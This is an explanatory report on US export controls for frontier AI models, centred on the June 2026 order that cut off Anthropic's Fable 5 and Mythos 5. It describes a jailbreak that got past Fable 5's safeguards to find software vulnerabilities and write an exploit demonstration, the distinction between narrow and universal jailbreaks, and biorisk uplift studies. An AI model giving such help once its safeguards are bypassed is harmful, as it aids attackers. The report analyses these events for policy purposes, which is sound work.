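# Can export controls on frontier AI models both prevent catastrophic misuse and keep American AI dominant?

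## The two goals and what it means to restrict a model

An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission before an item or technology goes abroad or to a foreign person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls that matter for artificial intelligence. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train AI systems, and in 2025 and 2026 the government turned to the models themselves. Officials have said they want both to keep American AI away from people who would use it for mass harm and to have the rest of the world adopt it.

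The two goals conflicted in June 2026. President Trump had told the Commerce Department in July 2025 to promote American AI abroad, but on 12 June 2026 his administration ordered Anthropic to withhold its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company understood the concern to be about cyberattacks, because someone had bypassed Fable 5's protections and used the model to look for flaws in software. Anthropic's account does not discuss biological weapons, so an argument for withholding a model because of the risk of biological attack needs separate evidence.

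### What there is to restrict

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may now be ordinary.

A model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever the user enters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, describes how developers make one. They design the arrangement of the operations, called the architecture, which at first yields almost meaningless output. Then they train the model on large quantities of data, while an algorithm adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters, called the model weights, until the output improves. Architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, but producing new weights takes large clusters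 of advanced chips, so a thief would want the weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model and instantly send more copies anywhere in the world.

Most users reach a model through an app or a programming interface, while its weights stay on the computers of the developer or a cloud provider. This is called hosted access, and it lets the developer refuse a request, keep a record of it, close an account, or switch the model off for everyone. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. Anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot monitor how they use it or recall the copies.

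It matters a good deal which of these a restriction is aimed at. Under the Diffusion Rule, exporters would have needed permission to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, starting with models that took at least 10²⁶ computational operations to train. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) listed the exceptions, among them all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The rule put no new limits on apps and programming interfaces. The order of June 2026 did reach hosted access, and with it the ordinary foreign subscriber. People call both measures export controls on AI models, but a foreign company that paid for a subscription would have noticed only one of them. (BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and a rule that took effect on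 19 November 2026 formally rescinded it and removed the control on weights, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out.)

### Uplift, safeguards and jailbreaks

The case for restricting a model at all depends on its uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools available without it:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the other tools at hand)

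In an invented example, a person with no laboratory training has a 2 per cent chance of completing a dangerous procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and a 5 per cent chance with a new model's help. The new model's uplift is three percentage points. If a freely downloadable model already gives the same person a 4 per cent chance, the new model's uplift falls to one point, even though its answers have not changed.

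Anthropic's protest against the June order was largely an argument of this type. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic maintained that other public models could find the same ones without a bypass. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, it applies only to cyber tasks and doesn't show what Fable 5 would add to a biological project.

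Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a hosted model from helping with dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past them. Anthropic's case relied on the difference between narrow jailbreaks, which get some forbidden help in specific circumstances, and universal ones, which open up a wide range of forbidden capabilities. By the company's account, its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic conceded that somebody probably will one day, and said it suspects no provider can currently build perfect resistance. It therefore combined several defences to limit what narrow jailbreaks yield, make universal ones hard to find, and monitor use closely enough to shut down an attack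 quickly. It keeps customer data for 30 days to support that monitoring. Whether a regulator tolerates an occasional jailbreak or sees each one as a reason to pull the model depends on whether it trusts the monitoring.

### What officials say they want

The Diffusion Rule contains the fullest official statement on misuse that the US government has attached to a control on models. Citing the intelligence community's 2024 threat assessment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that AI models could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful offensive cyber operations, serve advanced military and intelligence purposes, and assist in mass surveillance. It said that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply protocols and troubleshooting advice that would let a non-expert design and produce a weapon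 at low cost. BIS presented this as a forecast of what models would enable as they improved. In describing the danger, it cited other agencies' assessments and gave no measurements of how much any existing model added to it.

Two executive orders are the main texts on dominance. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which President Trump signed three days after taking office, made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), signed that July, expands on this goal by calling for other countries to adopt American technologies, standards and governance models, and to depend less on AI from America's adversaries. Neither order sets a numerical measure of success. In practice, dominance means a leading American share of world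 AI use, which analysts may measure by revenue, usage, downloads or adoption of American infrastructure.

The July order also created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package in five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as healthcare or education. Chosen packages can receive support including federal loans and loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. In April 2026, the Commerce Department invited applications through the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which added introductions to foreign governments and priority review of export licence applications. The call also said that a proposal would generally have a stronger case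 if the buyer was choosing between American technology and technology from a "country of concern", a statutory category.

Selection does not guarantee participants financing, a sale or an export licence. Industry groups still submitted 78 applications, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, and Commerce selected 33 consortia with 19 different lead companies. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported the choice in November. By then the government had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence".

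The Biden and Trump administrations each pursued both goals. The Biden administration introduced the Diffusion Rule with the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet that paired running the world's AI on American technology with denying that technology to adversaries in a single sentence. The Trump administration did much the same in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced new limits on chips together with a commitment to global adoption. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 pushes both administrations in this direction, because it treats technological leadership as a core national security interest and requires officials to keep evaluating how their controls affect it. An official who loses the market in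 order to stop misuse has therefore failed to do part of what the statute requires.

### Small groups and rival states

"Misuse" covers two different problems. One is an individual or small group that wants to do something terrible but does not know how. The other is a rival government that already employs weapons scientists and would use American AI to strengthen its armed forces, intelligence services or AI industry.

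A would-be attacker needs advice and has no use for a data centre. An ordinary hosted app will give him whatever its safeguards let through. Nationality is a poor guide to who he is, since he may be American, in which case export controls do not apply to him, or live in a friendly country that any sensible licensing scheme would favour. The measures suited to stopping him are safeguards, identity checks, monitoring, and care over which model weights developers publish.

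Guarding against rival states requires different tools. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews, describes what advocates of strict control fear. A host government could steal weights from a data centre on its soil or seize the building. Chinese intelligence could gain access to models more easily in countries with weak counter-espionage. The United States could also lose its lead over other countries. Licensing by country, limits on chips and secure storage of weights all address these fears, but they do little to stop a lone chemist from misusing a model through an ordinary subscription.

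Given this distinction, the Diffusion Rule's design looks odd. The rule cited the risk of non-experts making weapons as a reason for acting, but it set conditions by destination, with light ones for 18 allies and partners and strict ones for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It did not restrict the apps through which a non-expert would most likely use a frontier model. The design makes sense if developers' safeguards work, because a model keeps its safeguards while its weights stay on guarded servers, but a stolen copy may not. Theft also links the two problems, because if a state steals the weights and copies circulate, small groups can get them too.

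### Foreigners only, or everyone

A blanket export restriction denies a model to all foreign persons, whatever their country or purpose. General withholding keeps a model from the public at home and abroad. Much of the commentary on June 2026 treated these as the same thing, understandably, since Anthropic responded to the US order by turning off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to be sure of complying. But CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order "did not order a general public shutdown", and Americans could lawfully have gone on using both models. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* explains that a company can hardly separate citizens from foreigners overnight among the users of a mass-market product, and that some of the people who built and maintained the models were foreign nationals.

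So a blanket export restriction became general withholding in practice. The two still have different effects, and anyone who argues from the June case has to specify which one they mean. A restriction on foreigners costs the developer its foreign sales and leaves domestic attackers with full access. General withholding also costs the developer its domestic sales, but it stops domestic attackers from using that model.

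General withholding can be voluntary and partial. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that before the June order, Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to all users but restricted Mythos 5 to a closed group it calls Glasswing partners. Neither the American public nor the foreign public could use Mythos 5.

### Where the goals pull apart and where they meet

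A software company in São Paulo that had built its product on Fable 5 would have lost the model without warning on 12 June. It could wait, or it could rebuild on a model that the US government cannot switch off. Froman expects such replacements to be domestic or open-source models, the latter largely Chinese. If the company left, an American developer would lose a customer, and the restriction would have made nobody safer if the company was never a danger.

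The early evidence is testimony, which doesn't establish how many such companies exist. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, an unnamed industry source said customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said the thinking behind the exports program no longer seemed relevant to those making decisions. A consultant in the same report thought the episode might be a one-off. The White House called the order part of an effort to balance innovation and national security.

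Now suppose that the São Paulo company stays, and that one of its employees starts asking how to grow a dangerous pathogen. On a hosted American model, his requests pass through filters and are recorded, and the developer can close the account. An open-weight model running on the company's own server may have none of these safeguards. In this case, selling the American model also helps prevent misuse. Similar reasoning lies behind GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, which recommends promoting American AI in important foreign markets while enforcing strong security standards there, though GovAI is concerned more with Chinese competition than with pathogens. The sale doesn't stop the employee from downloading an open-weight model at home. How much he would lose by doing so depends on how far that model trails the American one.

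## How US export controls were applied to AI models in 2025 and 2026

The US government has applied export law to AI models twice. In January 2025 BIS published a general rule on model weights, which it never enforced. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two named models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Only the letter restricted hosted access, although BIS had advised companies for years that such access was not an export.

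### The weights control of January 2025

Export control works mostly from a list. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, each controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which exporters look up to see which destinations require a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule created a new number, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have to run continuously for about 116 days to reach that threshold.

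A threshold like this is easy to administer because a developer knows how much computation it has used before anyone has tested what the model can do. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained on biological sequences could be dangerous and still fall far below the threshold.

The exemptions for open-weight models, and for closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, rest, in effect, on the argument that a foreign buyer gains little uplift from a model worse than a free one. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time someone published a stronger open one.

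For the remaining weights, the terms depended on the destination. BIS also tried to stop companies from getting around the list. It added a foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to things made abroad with American technology. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also told cloud companies that helping to train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer headquartered in certain places was a warning sign. Otherwise a foreign company could have rented computers from an American provider, trained the model itself and kept the weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* gives the stated aim of the whole package, which also covered chips and their secure storage, as a "trusted technology ecosystem".

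Exporters never had to comply with the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives 15 May 2025 as the deadline for most of the changes and 15 January 2026 for the rest. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

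The formal rescission took another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long period in which companies could not be sure which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied. The rule that ended this uncertainty took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not mention model weights when announcing it, but the rule deleted ECCN 4E091 and, according to Holland & Knight, the foreign direct product rule for weights.

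When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the regulations still contained a classification for the weights of frontier models, but he did not use it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order's legal basis, considers the classification route unlikely because it treats the May 2025 announcement as a rescission. The classification would have been of little use anyway, because Anthropic was not sending weights to its subscribers.

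### The letter's legal grounds

In an is-informed letter, BIS tells an individual company that it needs a licence for specified exports, without publishing a rule. BIS can send the letter confidentially.

In a letter dated 12 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it had to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to a foreign national anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, gives these terms. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

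The law firm Mayer Brown set out the letter's two legal grounds in an analysis on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department establish interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

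Lutnick's stated concern followed the wording of section 744.22. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for the concern.

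The order's breadth is harder to defend. Section 744.22 concerns a limited set of countries, whereas the letter applied to every foreign person in the world, which Mayer Brown's lawyers called unprecedented. The worldwide scope could be justified on the grounds that an intelligence service can open an account through a front company in any country, but that reasoning also applies to front companies in the United States, and the letter did not restrict American customers.

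### Whether hosted access is an export

Even if the risk was real, the Commerce Department could require a licence only for an export, and it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything when it answered a foreign customer's prompt.

BIS's earlier advice is the main reason for doubt. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, BIS said that a company does not export software by letting someone use it remotely, so long as it hands over no technology or source code. BIS reasoned the same way about rented computing power, explaining in a passage quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Fable 5 customers are in much the same position, since they never see the weights, architecture or code.

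The word "technology" poses a further difficulty, because in export law it means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown's lawyers pointed out on Mondaq that Lutnick never identified the item for which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were needed. They also noted that the Commerce Department had previously treated weights or source code as the thing to control, never a model as such.

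The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a group of users asks a model a huge number of questions and trains their own model on the answers. This gives their model some of the original's abilities without a copy of its weights. Anthropic has often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to its models, so it is poorly placed to deny that a model's answers can transfer something valuable.

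Harvard Law Review's essay makes two points against this reply. First, BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. Second, the EAR already deal with a similar case in ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code, which is translated into object code that computers can run but people mostly cannot read. Although a determined engineer can work back from object code to something like the source, a company that gives object code to a foreign national inside the United States has not made an export under the EAR.

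The comparison is persuasive for ordinary subscribers but less so for a laboratory that runs thousands of accounts to copy a model, because the laboratory is actually extracting it. A control on mass querying would therefore have been easier to defend legally than a control on everyone abroad.

The same essay discusses another theory, suggested by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that each answer may itself be an item of technology if it contains information needed to develop something the EAR control. The company releases its answers to the customer, so this theory avoids the question of whether it releases the model. The theory would also suit a narrower rule, since a detailed answer about making a controlled item might need a licence but an answer on an unrelated subject would not. Lutnick's letter instead required a licence for the models themselves.

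Anthropic also had a possible defence in section 734.7 of the EAR, which exempts widely disseminated software. Fable 5 was open to the general public, although nobody outside the company received a copy. The government has a problem whether or not letting people use a model counts as releasing it. If it does, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the whole world on launch day, which begins to look like publication. If it does not, there was no export to license.

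The Treasury, which runs US sanctions under a different statute, might have been able to impose similar restrictions. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the Treasury from using that statute against "informational materials", a category that may include a chatbot's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. BIS had argued for the bill, according to WilmerHale, but it was still not law in November 2026. That makes the letter look like a claim to a power BIS had recently been asking for. It does not prove that BIS lacked the power, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have.

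The order's novelty drew protests within days. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported concern among developers and their customers. In the 18 June *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, Lutnick's critics in Congress called the order a significant new use of export powers with consequences for the whole American AI industry. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority under the statute. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

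### Foreign employees of AI laboratories

The government's legal position was stronger regarding some of Anthropic's own staff. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or an organisation incorporated elsewhere. If a model's weights are controlled, letting an Indian engineer open them in San Francisco therefore counts as an export to India.

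Harvard Law Review's essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. Staff who work directly on the weights are therefore in a different legal position from customers. A sales employee who only uses the model is closer to a subscriber, and the same doubts apply to both.

An order like the one of 12 June can deny model access to some of the people who would have to repair the safeguards that worried the government. Lutnick partly fixed this two weeks later by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model.

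Mayer Brown's lawyers observed that, on a broad reading of the letter, other developers could also need licences for foreign staff who develop or maintain their AI infrastructure, whether those staff work in the United States or abroad. On a narrower reading, the lawyers wrote, BIS is concerned with the offensive output of particular models and does not want to control AI models in general. The June letter does not settle which reading is right.

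### From launch to shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It required federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. It put Fable 5 on general release with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to the Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic describes what followed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

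According to Anthropic, a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, described a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Anthropic says the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Mayer Brown's lawyers, relying on press coverage, described a much more serious concern that the bypass gave access to unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits.

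How the report led to the letter is disputed. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, would neither confirm nor deny this when House Foreign Affairs Committee members questioned him in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed the decision to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

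Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to another Commerce Department office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their agreement to tell a company that it must apply for a licence. Fewer agencies therefore reviewed a requirement that cut off two models worldwide than might review an ordinary licence application.

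The letter reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, and took effect immediately. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, saying it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. This is the company's own account, though Froman's point about mass-market products makes it easy to believe.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, described the episode as a serious failure of Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic would not fix, while Anthropic called it a minor finding that much weaker models could reproduce.

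Anthropic tested its claim by trying the same tasks on other models. It reported that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest and cheapest Anthropic model in the comparison, could produce the same demonstration of the single exploit.

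If that is right, the uplift from this use of Fable 5 was close to zero. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, but its post does not name any outside body that repeated the comparison or give the number of attempts each model needed.

The test also did not fully address the government's worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep Fable 5 subscribers from using those abilities. Officials could reasonably care less about the flaws the Amazon researchers found than about what else the method might have unlocked.

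Anthropic says the Amazon technique unlocked nothing of the kind and yielded only routine defensive work. The company sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error, and it says the technique falls within that margin. An outsider would have to see the Amazon report to judge whether this is fair.

Sacks's charge that Anthropic would not fix the problem also rests on one person's account. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter against the technique before the end of June. This shows that it was willing to act once the order was in force, but not how it responded beforehand, and its timeline doesn't say when it first heard of the Amazon findings. The two accounts may be compatible. If Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial, it may well have declined to rush out a fix, and an official who thought the jailbreak was serious would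 call that a refusal.

According to Anthropic, the new filter blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company's engineers knew about the technique when they built the filter, so the figure does not show how well Fable 5 would resist a new jailbreak. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic added that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is reporting CAISI's opinion accurately, this is awkward for the government, because Kessler pointed to CAISI when Congress asked who had assessed the risk. Even extraordinarily strong safeguards can leave an unacceptable risk if the model is dangerous enough, but nobody in the government has published an assessment that argues this, and Lutnick did not argue it in his letter.

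### How the order ended

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second, quoted in part in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. Anthropic described these organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

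Fable 5 stayed under export controls four days longer than Mythos 5, although it was designed to be the safer product. That makes some sense if officials were considering who would have access, because the annex named the users of Mythos 5, while anyone with an email address could sign up for Fable 5.

On the same day, OpenAI announced a restricted launch of its own. According to Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of trusted partners. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider release. A request was enough to produce this limited launch, two weeks after every developer had seen the effect a letter could have.

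Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models and said that exporting them no longer required a licence. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after Anthropic had switched it off. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to the approved American organisations first. On 30 June, the company was still coordinating with the government over access for its other partners in the US and abroad, although the licence requirement had ended.

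Anthropic made several commitments as it resumed service:

- It would give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the tests.
- It would promptly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
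- It would set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government tests.
- It would work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different harmful tasks it opens up, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The first criterion measures uplift, and judging by Anthropic's own test, the Amazon technique would score low on it. The government has not committed to following the scale, so a company could still receive another letter over a jailbreak that scores low.

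The settlement does not fit the order's legal ground very well. Lutnick had cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. The only changes the public record shows between 12 and 30 June are a filter that applies equally to a user in Ohio and a user in Shanghai, and a closer working relationship between Anthropic and the government. Both are sensible responses to a jailbreak, but they have little to do with nationality, the only criterion the order had used to separate permitted users from forbidden ones.

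### Since July 2026

No second order of this kind had become public by early December 2026. BIS can send is-informed letters confidentially, so it could have issued another without the public knowing. The November 2026 rule contains a new is-informed clause, but it is in the provisions on chips and data centres.

Congress does not seem close to writing a model-specific control of its own either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists several bills on chip exports and a redrafted bill, the FRONTIER Act, on incident reporting, disclosure and audits. It mentions no export control on any particular model, but it does mention a proposal from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, for a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Such a power could support general withholding without requiring the government to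 call anything an export.

Officials have continued to threaten companies with export controls. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the June executive order. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has indicated that the administration would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

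The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result de facto licensing, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had used nearly the same words in June. They have a point, since a developer is not volunteering in the usual sense if it shows its model to the government because officials may otherwise shut off its foreign sales. The framework's terms are hard to assess, however. The administration had still not released the framework when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined it in October, and it was unclear which models it covered.

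### What export law can and cannot cover

Export control has the firmest legal basis when weights leave the country or foreign nationals handle them inside it. The removal of ECCN 4E091 ended the standing licence requirement for weights, but BIS can still impose one on a single company by letter. Whether the law covers hosted access is contestable. In practice that may matter less than it should, because a company that faces criminal penalties will usually obey before it contests an order. Anthropic obeyed, and a customer went to court.

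Export controls do not apply to Americans using a model in the United States, and a developer that had already verified its customers' identities could have kept serving those users in June. The controls also do not cover published weights for most purposes. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export rules can still work for such models, but only at the right chokepoints. Models that foreign companies train and host abroad are even harder to control. For example, a letter to Anthropic does not change how Kimi K2.7 responds to someone asking about software flaws.

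The June order is a weak precedent for restricting AI models over biological risk. Lutnick relied on a provision about military intelligence, and a lone attacker who wants to grow a pathogen is not a military-intelligence user. BIS can also send is-informed letters under Section 744.4 of the same regulations, which covers exports that contribute to chemical and biological weapons. To do so for an AI model, BIS would have to find an unacceptable risk that the model would contribute to such a weapon, and Lutnick did not claim such a finding in June.

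## How a restriction could prevent a biological attack, and how that is measured

A restriction on an AI model can prevent a biological attack only by interrupting the steps that lead to it: someone decides to cause mass harm, obtains a capable model, gets useful help from it, completes the practical work and carries out the attack. An access restriction acts on the second step, obtaining the model. Someone who cannot obtain the model cannot get its help, but still has the motive and can still rent a laboratory and order materials.

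Other measures act on the other links. Safeguards limit the help a hosted model gives, and suppliers can check who is buying materials. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the think-tank RAND warns that no single safeguard will be enough and lists access restriction as one layer alongside precursor screening, misuse detection, and deterrence and response.

Biological attacks are rare mainly because few people want to commit one, and those who do seldom have the skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes this view to David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with long-term risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that a powerful model would give the skill to people who now have only the motive. He also expects it to help some people who already have the skill do more damage.

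The benefit of a restriction can be written as a product:

attacks prevented = number of people who try × share of them the rule shuts out × uplift they lose

In a hypothetical example, 100 people attempt a biological attack over some period, and the rule denies the model to 60 of them, which lowers each one's chance of success by half a percentage point. The rule then prevents 0.3 attacks on average, which is a great deal if one attack could kill millions. If an open-weight model gives those 60 people the same help, the rule prevents nothing. The formula leaves out Amodei's point about larger attacks and assumes that the model does not change how many people try.

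Nobody has a reliable count of would-be attackers, and the share that a restriction would keep from using a model depends on how officials write it. Researchers have therefore concentrated on uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to carry out an attack.

### Tests of what a model can answer

The cheapest method is to give a model a test and compare its score with those of experts. The non-profit SecureBio developed the best-known test in this field, the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on troubleshooting experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, while the latest models, working alone, scored 55 to 61 per cent. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to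 METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do.

High marks like these show that a model can produce good answers when an expert writes the question. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could extract the answers from AI models. Participants worked on eight groups of biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between using several models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with either the models or the internet alone.

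Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

The comparison with experts probably makes the novices look better than they were, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time. The written results also depend heavily on ten people. But an effect of that size is hard to dismiss, and the novices may have been able to gain more, since the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

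These examinations mostly leave out failed experiments and ambiguous results. Partly for this reason, OpenAI published a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks with raw experimental data in November 2026 (*Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*). *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records and asked AI agents to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next step, although their responses to a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

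An attacker with no scientific training could not supply the hint. That is mildly reassuring, but LabBench is a start-up's own benchmark, each agent attempted each task once, and the criteria follow the original laboratory's decisions, when other choices may also have been sensible.

### Red-teaming

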